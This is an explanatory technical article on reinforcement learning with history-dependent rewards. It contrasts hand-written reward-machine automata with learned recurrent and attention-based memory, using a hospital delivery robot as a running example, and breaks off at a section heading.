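# Learned memory versus explicit automaton memory in reinforcement learning with history-dependent objectives

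## What is a history-dependent objective, and where can its memory be kept?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that controls something such as a robot or a game character) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. Training changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time.

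Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the next reward depends only on the current state and action. In many ordinary tasks, it also depends on what happened earlier. For example, a courier should collect a parcel before going to the delivery address, but a photograph of the courier on the doorstep does not show whether it collected the parcel first. An agent with such a history-dependent objective needs memory. One option is to train a neural network that carries a summary of the past from step to step, with training alone determining what the summary contains. Another is to write down a finite automaton, a short list of states with rules for moving between them, run it alongside the agent, and give the agent the automaton's current state as an extra input.

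### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the notation of *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), it consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 on the sixth step adds 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

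"Markov" means that p and r take no input from before the current step. In an MDP with no time limit, some optimal policy is therefore deterministic and depends only on the current state. Nearly all solution methods rely on this.

### When the reward depends on the past

A non-Markovian objective is a reward or requirement whose value depends on earlier events as well as on the present state and action. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should bring coffee after each request, close doors it has opened, or enter a restricted area only after getting permission. The paper replaces the reward function r with a function R that takes the whole sequence of states and actions so far. There are infinitely many such sequences, so R can't be written out as a table, and the designer needs a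 compact description of the histories that matter.

The running example is a hospital robot that has to make a delivery to a ward. It starts contaminated. Passing through a decontamination station makes it clean (event d), and touching certain objects contaminates it again (event c). Entering the ward (event w) ends the episode, with a reward of 1 if the robot is clean and 0 if it is contaminated. The environment state includes the robot's position and surroundings, but not whether it is contaminated.

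The robot can reach the ward door by way of the station or straight from the start. Stepping in should earn 1 after the first history and 0 after the second, but a function r(s, a, s′) must return the same number for both because the position, action and resulting position are identical.

Choosing ordinary rewards more cleverly does not solve this problem in general. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves this with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car can wait where it is or drive to the station and back, and its score is its long-run average reward per step. A car that visits once and then waits for ever has an average equal to the reward for waiting. A car that never visits also waits for ever, so it has the same average. Whatever the rewards are, if visiting once is optimal, then never visiting is optimal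 too. The proof concerns average reward, but discounted rewards also cannot capture this family of objectives in general.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a broader result. They consider tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and for each type they find environments and tasks that no Markov reward function captures. They also explain why rewards should not be allowed to depend on history in arbitrary ways, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length and a learner would have to treat each one separately. Automata avoid this problem by sorting histories of any length into a small number of classes.

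### Events and the reward machine

The automaton takes events as input, not positions or camera images. An event is a task-relevant fact about a single step, either true or false. A detector called the labelling function supplies the events. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a map L(s, a, s′) from one step to the set of events that occurred in it. For the robot, L outputs d when the step passes through the station, c when the gripper closes on a listed object, w when the step crosses the ward threshold, and the empty set otherwise. In this building, the three events never occur in the same step. Someone has to write L by hand for every environment and task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) describe this work as the main obstacle to wider use.

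A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. It consists of a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, a set F of terminal states, a function δᵤ(u, σ) that gives the next state when the machine is in state u and the events σ occur, and a function δᵣ(u, σ) that gives the reward. The general definition in *Reward Machines* lets each state output a reward function of s, a and s′, but single numbers are enough for the robot's task. The robot's machine has four states. Each entry in the table gives the next state and the reward.

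| Current state | d | c | w | no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contaminated (initial) | clean, 0 | contaminated, 0 | violated, 0 | contaminated, 0 |
| clean | clean, 0 | contaminated, 0 | delivered, 1 | clean, 0 |
| delivered | episode over | | | |
| violated | episode over | | | |

The machine can be drawn as two circles, contaminated and clean, with arrows in both directions between them. Another arrow leads from clean to delivered, and another from contaminated to violated. *RM-VLM* (2026), a paper on producing such machines from task descriptions in plain language, calls end states like delivered accepting and end states like violated rejecting.

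Suppose the robot decontaminates, brushes against a used trolley, returns to the station and then enters the ward. Without the quiet steps, the events are d, c, d, w, and the machine passes through contaminated, clean, contaminated, clean, delivered. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each machine state as a record of the agent's progress toward its goal. The agent can also lose progress, as it does here when touching the trolley returns the machine from clean to contaminated.

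Positions appear nowhere in the table. The same machine serves any floor plan, provided somebody rewrites the labelling function.

### The product process

The automaton state is the machine's current node, one of the four names above. The product process is the decision process whose state is the pair (s, u) of environment state and automaton state. Its transition rule is

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

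This process is Markovian. The environment is Markovian, so s′ depends only on s and a. The labelling function takes only s, a and s′ as input, and the machine's next state and reward depend only on u and the events just detected. Earlier history isn't needed, because u already records the part of it that the objective depends on. At the ward door, (door, clean) and (door, contaminated) are now different states, so the same step can earn a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other.

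The construction preserves the original problem. Brafman and colleagues prove that the extended process assigns the same rewards to corresponding trajectories. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) states that each policy on the product has an equivalent history-dependent policy on the original process, and vice versa. An optimal policy for the product, which depends only on (s, u), therefore does as well as any policy that uses the full history. For the hospital robot, one bit of memory (clean or contaminated) is enough, however long its history.

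Any standard algorithm now applies. Tabular Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return that follows action a from the pair (s, u), and after each step moves it toward

δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)) + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′).

Compared with ordinary Q-learning, the only novelty is the extra index u.

Tracking the automaton's state alongside the robot's position enlarges the state space. In a building with 400 positions, a two-state automaton gives the robot 800 pairs of position and automaton state in which it must make a decision. If a designer adds further requirements, each with its own automaton, the numbers of states multiply, so ten two-state automata can produce 1,024 combinations. Brafman and colleagues show that some of this growth is unavoidable, because the combined automaton cannot be made smaller when each individual automaton is already as small as possible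 and the rewards must stay separate.

### What a finite automaton can express

A regular language is a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises, or equivalently a set that some regular expression describes. Write n for a step with no event. The successful histories of the hospital robot are then exactly those that match

(n | c | d)\* d n\* w

that is, anything at all short of entering the ward, then a decontamination, then only quiet steps, then the ward. The star means "any number of times, including none".

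Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine with a single state can express every Markovian reward, and that one with more states can express any reward that depends on history only through a finite set of regular expressions. This covers objectives involving sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. It also covers counting up to a fixed number, as in "enter after at least three decontaminations", though this requires a few more states. Reward machines cannot express objectives that require counting without an upper limit, such as "decontaminate at least as often as you have touched contaminated objects", because a finite set of states cannot hold an arbitrarily large tally.

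Designers often prefer to state a requirement in logic and have software build the automaton. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements over time. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→), it has operators such as □, "at every step from now on", ◇, "at some later step", and U, "until". The robot's safety requirement is never to enter the ward while contaminated, and in LTL it reads

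(¬w W d) ∧ □(c → (¬w W d)).

Here W is a weaker "until", so ¬w W d forbids w until d occurs, or forever if d never occurs. The first half of the formula covers the contaminated start, and the second half covers every later contamination.

We can translate the formula into an automaton by working out, after each event, what remains to be satisfied. At the start, the whole formula remains. Once d occurs, the first half is satisfied and only the □ part remains. If c then occurs, entering is banned again and the whole formula remains. If w occurs during the ban, the remainder is "false", and no later event can change that. Only these three remainders can arise, and they are the automaton's states: contaminated, clean and violated. Brafman and colleagues build their automata forward in much the same way, with sets of subformulas as states.

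The approach works for safety requirements because a violation always shows up after finitely many steps. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) uses this fact by negating the formula and building a finite automaton that accepts exactly the violating sequences. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the opposite convention, a "safety automaton" that accepts a sequence when its last state belongs to a designated safe set.

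Short formulas can in principle produce enormous automata. For LDLf, a logic over finite sequences that covers all regular languages, Brafman and colleagues give a worst case that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though they report that in practice the automata are usually quite small. (LTL restricted to finite sequences covers somewhat less than the regular languages.)

Some LTL requirements, such as "return to the charging dock again and again, for ever", cannot be judged satisfied or violated at any finite time. Automata for such requirements accept or reject an infinite run according to which states it visits infinitely often, and for this reason *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines below LTL in expressive power. The gap is narrower than that ranking suggests, because *Reinforcement Learning with LTL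 and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that every objective of this infinite kind has a reward machine for which any policy that maximizes long-run average reward is also optimal for the objective. However, the machine in the proof would be impractical to draw by hand, since it reads states and actions as well as events, records every transition seen so far, and is exponential in size.

### What a policy without the automaton state is missing

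In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment has a state s but the agent receives only an observation o, drawn with some probability ω(o | s). The latest observation may leave out something that matters, so an optimal policy may have to consider every observation and action since the start. An agent that knows p and ω can condense all of this into a belief state, a probability b(s) for each possible state. After action a and observation o the new belief is

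b′(s′) ∝ ω(o | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where ∝ means "up to a factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1". Beliefs are Markovian again. A learning agent usually does not have the model that the formula calls for.

If the automaton state u is withheld from the hospital robot's policy, the underlying process still consists of pairs (s, u), but the policy receives only s. It therefore faces a POMDP, even if the robot's sensors are flawless. This partial observability is mild, because the robot always starts contaminated and each event changes u in a fixed way. An observer who knew the automaton and saw every event would always know u with certainty. The information missing from the current s was all available to the policy at earlier steps.

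A small example shows how much this omission reduces the return. Suppose a building has five cells in a row, with the station at the left end, the ward at the right end, the robot in the middle, and no contaminating objects. The best plan is two steps left and four steps right, for a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59. A deterministic policy that sees only the current cell must make the same choice in the middle cell on the way out and on the way back, so the robot either enters the ward contaminated or never enters, and the return is zero. Randomness helps a little. If the robot goes left or right with equal probability in each of the three inner cells and always steps right from the station, it succeeds in half of its episodes, and the successful ones take 20 steps on average instead of six. If it goes left with probability 0.8 in the inner cells, success rises to 94 percent, but the walk from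 station to ward alone averages 220 steps.

History can also matter when the objective doesn't depend on it. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) and *DeepDFA* (2026) both distinguish processes whose rewards depend on history from processes whose transitions do. A reward machine that reproduces the reward may therefore not give a policy the memory it needs, as an example in *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) shows. An agent presses a button in one room, a cookie appears at random in one of two others, and eating it earns a reward of 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. A machine with one state reproduces this reward perfectly, because eating a cookie is an event of the current step, but it gives the agent no memory. The agent needs to track where the cookie might be, which takes four states: no cookie, cookie in either the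 green or the blue room, cookie in the green room, and cookie in the blue room.

They call a machine "perfect" when its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. Optimal policies that use a perfect machine's state are optimal for the original POMDP, and a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. The hospital machine is perfect as long as the robot knows its position and surroundings. With a poor camera, the robot might not know these, and the policy would then need memory beyond the automaton state.

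### Three designs

In the first design, a person writes the machine and the labelling function, or translates the machine from a formula, and the policy has the form π(a | s, u), where u is the automaton state. This memory is explicit because the machine updates u outside the policy network, and training does not change how it does so. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) applies this design to partially observed problems by adding the state of a perfect machine to the agent's observation, which makes the problem Markovian. Krug and Neider remove the need for a separate labelling function by using formulas on the machine's transitions that test the raw observation directly.

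The second design learns the memory end to end. A recurrent network carries a hidden state hₜ, a vector of numbers that it updates from the previous vector and the latest input, while an attention-based network looks back over a stored window of past inputs. The policy has the form π(a | s, h). The designer does not encode contamination in the network, so the hidden state comes to register it only if doing so raises the return during training. Umili and colleagues note that such networks require no prior knowledge of the task, but that nothing guarantees the features they extract make the problem Markovian.

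The third design learns the automaton from recorded experience, then uses it as the first design does. Toro Icarte and colleagues, in the cookie study, keep a hand-written labelling function and search for a machine with a limited number of states. For each combination of machine state and current events, they count how many different sets of events came next in the recorded data, and they prefer the machine that keeps these counts small. A machine that uses the same state for "cookie in the green room" and "cookie in the blue room" scores badly because more sets of events can follow that state. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) instead uses Angluin's algorithm, a query-based method that always finds the smallest machine, and tests it on an office robot that must remember who asked for mail and who asked for a doughnut.

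*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also does without the labelling function. Its learner received only state trajectories from an expert that shuttled between a pickup point and a drop-off point in a small warehouse while avoiding a danger zone. From these it recovered the correct reward machine and assigned distinct labels to the pickup, drop-off and danger cells. It returned twelve solutions, which differed only in their label names.

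## How do recurrent and attention-based policies learn what to remember?

A policy with learned memory does not receive the automaton state, so its network has to keep its own record of the past. Suppose that at step t the hospital robot's network receives a vector eₜ containing the robot's position and two indicators, d for decontamination and c for contamination, each equal to 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. A robot with only a camera would also have to learn to detect these events. Even with the indicators, training has to find weights that let the network store which event happened most recently until the robot reaches the ward.

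### Storing one bit in an LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is the classic recurrent design. Its hidden state has two parts, a cell mₜ that holds the memory and an output hₜ that the policy reads. At each step the network computes

forget gate: fₜ = σ(W₁eₜ + V₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

input gate: iₜ = σ(W₂eₜ + V₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

output gate: gₜ = σ(W₃eₜ + V₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

candidate: m̃ₜ = tanh(W₄eₜ + V₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

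new cell: mₜ = fₜ ⊙ mₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ m̃ₜ

new output: hₜ = gₜ ⊙ tanh(mₜ)

In these equations, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1, tanh lies between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights W, V and b. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell to keep, and the input gate controls how much of the candidate to add.

The robot needs only one entry of the cell. With d and c as the two indicators, the weights can be set by hand so that f = σ(5 − 10(d + c)), i = σ(−5 + 10(d + c)), m̃ = tanh(6d − 6c) and the output gate stays near 1. The cell starts at 0. When the robot passes the station, f falls to 0.007 and i rises to 0.993, so the cell replaces its old value with about 0.99. When the robot touches a contaminated object, the cell changes to about −0.99. When neither event occurs, f is 0.993, i is 0.007 and the candidate m̃ is 0, so the cell keeps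 99.3 percent of its value. This lets the policy enter the ward only when the entry is clearly positive.

The stored value shrinks from 0.99 to 0.51 after 100 quiet steps, and to about 0.001 after 1,000. Doubling all the numbers inside the two gates would leave 0.96 after 1,000 steps. Feeding h back into the candidate works even better. If the candidate becomes tanh(6d − 6c + 3h), the cell settles near 0.98 and stays there for any number of quiet steps, because each step adds back as much as the cell loses.

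The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler variant of the LSTM, with a single vector h and two gates. It keeps a share 1 − z of the old value and adds a share z of the new one, so the shares add up to 1, as f and i do in the robot's example.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) says that the hidden state is usually interpreted as a filter that compresses past observations and actions into an approximate belief state.

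### Looking up the past with attention

An attention-based network keeps a record of past steps and searches it at every decision. For each recorded step j it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, both linear functions of eⱼ, and for the current step it computes a query qₜ. With keys of length n, step j receives the weight

αⱼ = exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√n) / Σᵢ exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√n),

and the output is the weighted average Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a step whose key matches the query well dominates the average.

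Attention can find the latest c or d if each step has a value of 1 for d, −1 for c and 0 for a quiet step. The match score is 10 for a step with an event and 0 for a quiet one, minus the step's age, which the network can obtain from a position encoding. If c occurred five steps ago and d two steps ago, they score 5 and 8. The exponential turns these scores into weights of about 5 and 95 percent, and the output is 0.90. If the robot now touches another contaminated object, the new event scores 10 and the output turns negative. The old d stays in the record but has little weight, so the network doesn't have to erase it.

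The same scoring fails over longer gaps. A decontamination 30 steps ago scores −20, which is lower than the current quiet step, so the output is close to 0. Training would have to produce a larger bonus for events.

Most implementations also limit the record to a context window of recent steps. With a window of 512 steps, a single attention layer gives the same output for any two histories with the same last 512 steps, whatever its weights. The window must therefore be at least as long as the memory length, the number of recent steps that the agent must know.

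### Dropping the nonlinearity

A third family of networks updates its hidden state by the linear recurrence

xₜ = Λxₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where x is the hidden state, Λ is a matrix, often diagonal, and uₜ is the encoded input (not the automaton state u of the previous section). Starting from zero, repeated substitution gives xₜ = uₜ + Λuₜ₋₁ + Λ²uₜ₋₂ + …, so the present state is a weighted sum of past inputs.

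Linear recurrent networks are faster to train because two consecutive updates combine into one update of the same form. A parallel processor can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge those pairs, and cover 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. An LSTM needs 1,024 rounds because its gates at each step depend on the previous step's output. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that linear networks also perform strongly on partially observable benchmarks.

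With a constant Λ, however, an event cannot clear the memory. Let x be a single number and the input be 1 for d and −1 for c. If Λ = 1, the sequence d, d, c leaves x = 1, which is positive even though the robot is contaminated. If Λ = 0.5, the latest event outweighs all earlier ones combined, but its contribution to x shrinks to about a millionth of its original size after 20 steps without another event.

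An input-dependent Λ solves this problem. If Λ is 0 when c or d occurs and 1 otherwise, the model stores, keeps and replaces the bit exactly. Training can still run in parallel because Λ depends on the input and not on the hidden state. The minGRU and minLSTM, simplified versions of the GRU and LSTM, also remove the hidden state from their gates, so they lack the kind of feedback that held the LSTM cell at 0.98.

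Zhao and colleagues show more generally when a linear memory can reproduce a belief state exactly. The belief update, written in logarithms, is nonlinear in general, but it becomes linear when each action only permutes the hidden states of the environment. If the environment departs from such a permutation with a small probability of order ε, a suitable linear filter misidentifies the state at a rate of order ε log(1/ε), which is also the best rate that nonlinear filtering achieves. This result does not cover the robot's decontamination station, which sends both "clean" and "contaminated" to "clean" and so is not a permutation, but a reset with Λ = 0 handles it.

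They also tested whether training finds the memory that the theory predicts. In their RingWorld game, an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and observes only the number of the beacon that seems strongest. Some agents were given a linear filter or an exact belief filter built from knowledge of the game, while others trained a linear memory from scratch. The exact belief, normalised to probabilities, gave the highest returns. A standard linear memory needed 256 numbers to match a trained 12-number memory with the same structure as the theoretical filter. Both earned lower returns than the filters built in advance, so in this small game, at least, the difficulty was finding the right weights.

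### How rewards shape the memory

In the simplest policy-gradient method, each update makes the actions of an episode more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Suppose an untrained robot wanders through the station at step 10, happens to enter the ward at step 40 and earns a reward of 1. The update raises the probability of entering given h₄₀. Computing h₄₀ applies the same weights 40 times, so the gradient must include their effect at every step. Backpropagation through time treats the 40 steps as a network 40 layers deep and applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first. If h₄₀ carries even a faint trace of the station visit, and episodes with that trace earn more, repeated updates strengthen it.

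To learn what to remember, an LSTM needs a training signal that reaches back from the reward to the step where the information appeared. Along the LSTM's cell state, the effect of step 10 on step 40 is roughly the product of the 30 forget gates in between. If the gates start at 0.5, this product is about one billionth, which is an example of the vanishing gradient problem. If they start at 0.993, it is 0.82. Training can hardly lengthen a memory that does not already last long enough to affect the reward, so designers often initialise the forget gate with a positive bias, which makes the cell retain most of its contents from the start of training.

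Training on long episodes also takes a lot of computer memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of every step until the backward pass reaches them. Many implementations therefore cut episodes into pieces. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) used pieces of 80 steps, with neighbouring pieces overlapping by 40. Training then cannot use a reward at the ward to adjust how the network recorded a station visit 200 steps earlier. The robot may still learn to store the bit on short trips and then carry it through longer ones.

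When a recurrent policy trains on a segment from the middle of an episode in a replay buffer, it needs a starting hidden state. Starting from zero discards the earlier history, and recomputing the state from the beginning of the episode is slow. The learner can instead save each hidden state alongside the experience, but *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) explains that the saved states become less accurate as the network's weights change. Another option is burn-in, which runs the current network over the first part of the segment to rebuild a plausible state before learning from the rest.

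Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and derived a training strategy from their experiments. The resulting agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best result on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. Later evidence on the individual remedies is mixed. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* found no gain from using saved states instead of starting from a zero state with burn-in. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) refreshed hidden states during training and found no notable improvement, contrary to an earlier report. A saved automaton state does not become stale, because a state such as "clean" keeps its meaning when the policy's weights change.

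### Stabilising transformers

Attention gives the gradient a shorter path because the output at step 40 depends directly on the record of step 10. Transformers, which stack many attention layers, had replaced LSTMs in much of language processing by 2019 but had failed in reinforcement learning. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D worlds. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, an LSTM reached 99.3 after 10 billion steps and a standard transformer reached 5.0.

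Their gated transformer, GTrXL, makes two changes. A transformer layer contains an attention part and a small feedforward network, and the standard design adds each part's output to its input and then normalises the sum. GTrXL normalises only what enters each part, which leaves an unobstructed path from the observation to the policy. It also replaces the addition with a GRU-style gate that operates between layers instead of between time steps. If x is a part's input and y its output, the gate returns

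(1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ x̂, with z = σ(Wy + Ux − b),

where x̂ is a candidate computed from x and y. With b = 2 and small initial weights, z starts near 0.12 and most of x passes through unchanged. The policy therefore begins close to one that uses only the current observation. Parisotto and colleagues suggest that this helps because agents often need reactive skills, such as moving around, before memory is of any use to them. In a maze task, runs with b = 2 learned much faster than runs with b = 0.

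Moving the normalisation raised the DMLab-30 score to 107.0, and adding the gate raised it to 117.6. The gate also made training more stable. Across 25 training configurations on the maze task, 16 percent of runs diverged with the normalisation change alone, and none diverged once the gate was added. Part of GTrXL's advantage over the LSTM may come from size, since it had 66.4 million parameters and the LSTM had 9.25 million. A thinner GTrXL scored 111.5 with 22.4 million parameters, still more than twice as many as the LSTM.

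Each of GTrXL's 12 layers attends to a record of 512 steps. Because the records in higher layers already draw on earlier steps, information can in principle travel up to 6,144 steps. Gradients do not pass into the stored records, so backpropagation is truncated here too.

### Treating the memory update as an action

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, remove the long backward chain by making the memory update a random choice. The agent has a finite set of internal states. At each step it draws a new one, Sₜ, from a distribution ν that depends on the previous internal state, the previous action and the new observation. It then draws an action Aₜ from a distribution φ that depends only on Sₜ. Write Rₜ for the total reward from step t to the end of the episode, and J for its expected value over the whole episode. Their theorem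 states that

∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ (∇log ν(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ) + ∇log φ(Aₜ | Sₜ)) ].

Each term in the gradient involves a single step. If the robot happens to switch its internal state from 0 to 1 at the station and later earns the reward, the update makes that switch more likely, just as it would for a successful movement. *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (2023) had derived a similar gradient for POMDPs. Kar and colleagues prove theirs for any process whose observations and rewards depend on the whole history. Their agent resembles an automaton with learned transitions, although these are random and encoded in a neural network.

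Without the chain, the method's learning signal is noisy. A reward at the ward reinforces every memory choice on the way, and only averaging over many episodes separates the relevant choices from the irrelevant ones. The convergence bound that accompanies the theorem scales as H³·⁵/√K for episodes of length H and K training episodes. Doubling the episode length therefore requires 128 times as many episodes to keep the same bound, although the bound may be far from tight. It also guarantees only that the gradient approaches zero, which can happen at a poor policy. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) has the same limitation. Its learning procedure converges when the memory update is held fixed, but the quality of the updates found by searching over memories is hard to characterise without further assumptions about the environment.

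Kar and colleagues compared their method with two that train memory to predict future observations. They used five small tasks, including a maze with ambiguous observations and a pole-balancing problem with hidden positions. Their method had the highest median result in all five, over ten runs each. The curves fluctuated more in the navigation tasks, as one would expect from the noise in the gradient. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so the tests provide little evidence about long histories.

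### A summary of fixed size

*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with recurrence for in-context reinforcement learning, in which a policy with frozen weights adapts to a new task only through what accumulates in its memory. Its recurrent summary memory gives a transformer a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and a summary of four vectors, and the transformer attends to both at every decision. When the buffer is full, four learned queries attend to the old summary and the buffer. A linear map turns the results into a new summary, which replaces the old one, and the buffer empties. Training uses rewards alone, and gradients pass back through every rewrite of the summary.

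Wang and colleagues trained all policies on tasks of at most 500 steps and then ran them for 4,000. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and door. In MazeRunner, it learns an unfamiliar set of controls while navigating a maze. The table gives each agent's average successes per 500 steps and peak memory use.

| Memory | Doors, first 500 steps | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 | Doors after a layout change | Storage |
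|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 249.9 KB |
| GRU | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 KB |
| Full-history transformer | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 24.58 MB |

On Key-to-Door, the memories performed about equally well up to the length seen in training and differed only beyond it. In the long maze runs, the full-history transformer almost stopped reaching goals, even though it kept every record. Its contexts were by then much longer than any in training. Wiping its memory at the start of each attempt did not prevent the decline, so an excess of old records cannot fully explain it. The GRU held up far better, using about one eightieth of the summary agent's storage. The ranking differed on CountRecall, a card-counting task of fixed length. On questions about cards no longer in the summary agent's buffer, the full-history transformer answered 99.8 percent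 correctly, the summary agent 98.6 percent and the GRU 93.7 percent.

Blocking the gradient each time the summary was rewritten lowered overall accuracy on CountRecall from 0.989 to 0.914, whereas removing the summary lowered it to 0.680, so training with truncated gradients still learned most of the useful memory. Adding each new summary to the old one, instead of replacing it, worked at the training length but failed in the long maze runs, where the summary grew to tens of times its normal size. The linear recurrence with Λ = 1 has the same weakness on a small scale, since it can add to its total but never reset it.

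The summary's contents affect the agent's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced one room's summary with another's, the agent tended to visit the other room's key location first. The results come from only three training runs per design, and even the summary agent recovered in only about a third of the new Key-to-Door layouts.

### Computation and storage per step

An LSTM layer with n inputs and n cells performs about 8n² multiplications per step and carries 2n numbers to the next step, regardless of how long the episode has lasted. A GRU performs about 6n² and carries n. A diagonal linear recurrence performs n multiplications for the recurrence, plus those needed to encode the input.

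Full-history attention needs more computation and storage as time passes. At step t, each layer performs about 2nt multiplications to compare and average records, and stores 2nt numbers. For n = 256, comparing and averaging alone take as many multiplications as the LSTM's whole update at about step 1,000. Wang and colleagues calculate that their three-layer version adds 6 KB per step, or about 5 GB after a day of control at ten decisions per second. A sliding window or a recurrent summary caps both computation per step and storage. The summary agent never attends to more than 40 entries, but its training still replays complete tasks, so training memory grows with task length.

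The hospital robot's automaton needs one table lookup per step and one bit of storage during the episode. The labelling function must also run, and if it is a neural network that processes camera images, it can require far more computation than the lookup.

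## What can a learner do with an automaton that it cannot do with a hidden state?

When the hospital robot is at work, running its automaton takes one table lookup per step. During training, the learner can also use the table to look up what each step would have earned in every other automaton state, and so learn how a clean robot should behave from the movements of a contaminated one.

Plain Q-learning on the product process instead treats (door, contaminated) and (door, clean) as unrelated states, and each real step changes only the entry q(s, u, a) for the automaton state u that the robot was in. If the robot enters the ward contaminated a hundred times, it learns that this earns 0 but nothing about entering clean, although the doorway and the movement are the same. *Reward Machines*, by Toro Icarte and colleagues, uses this method as its baseline.

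### Counterfactual experience

Their main alternative is counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). A counterfactual experience is a training example that recomputes a real step as if the automaton had been in another state. In the tabular version, the learning rate α is the fraction by which each update moves an entry toward its target.

1. Give every entry q(s, u, a) a starting value.
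2. At the start of an episode, put the machine in its initial state u₀ and read the environment's initial state s.
3. Choose an action a for the pair (s, u), usually the one with the highest q, but with a small probability ε a random one.
4. Carry out a, observe the new state s′, and run the labelling function to get the events σ = L(s, a, s′).
5. For every non-terminal machine state ū, including the real one, look up the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū, σ) and the next state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, σ).
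6. For every ū, move q(s, ū, a) a fraction α of the way toward r̄ + γ max over a′ of q(s′, ū′, a′), or toward r̄ alone if s′ or ū′ is terminal.
7. Continue from s′ and the real next machine state δᵤ(u, σ), and repeat from line 3 until the episode ends.

Product Q-learning is the same program with ū restricted to the real state u.

Suppose all entries start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and the robot walks into the ward contaminated, which triggers event w. In the machine's table, the row for contaminated gives a reward of 0 and the next state violated, as actually happened. The row for clean gives a reward of 1 and the next state delivered, so q(door, clean, enter) rises from 0 to 0.5 even though the robot has never been clean. The next time the robot steps from the corridor to the door, still contaminated, the clean version of that step has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its entry rises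 to 0.225. By the time the robot first passes through the decontamination station, its Q-table may already contain much of the route from there to the ward.

A successful delivery can also be reused as an example of a contaminated robot entering the ward and earning 0, without putting anyone at risk.

Each of these examples uses a real environment transition, and only the automaton state, the reward and the next automaton state are recomputed. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that this is legitimate because the automaton does not alter the environment's dynamics, so action a in state s leads to s′ with the same probability whatever state the automaton is in.

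The convergence theorem for CRM depends on the same fact. Under the theorem, CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, where a state is a pair (s, u). Each counterfactual example follows the product's transition probabilities, so Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof for ordinary Q-learning applies directly. That proof also requires bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. The theorem does not cover learners that replace the table with a neural network.

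### Why a hidden state cannot be swapped in

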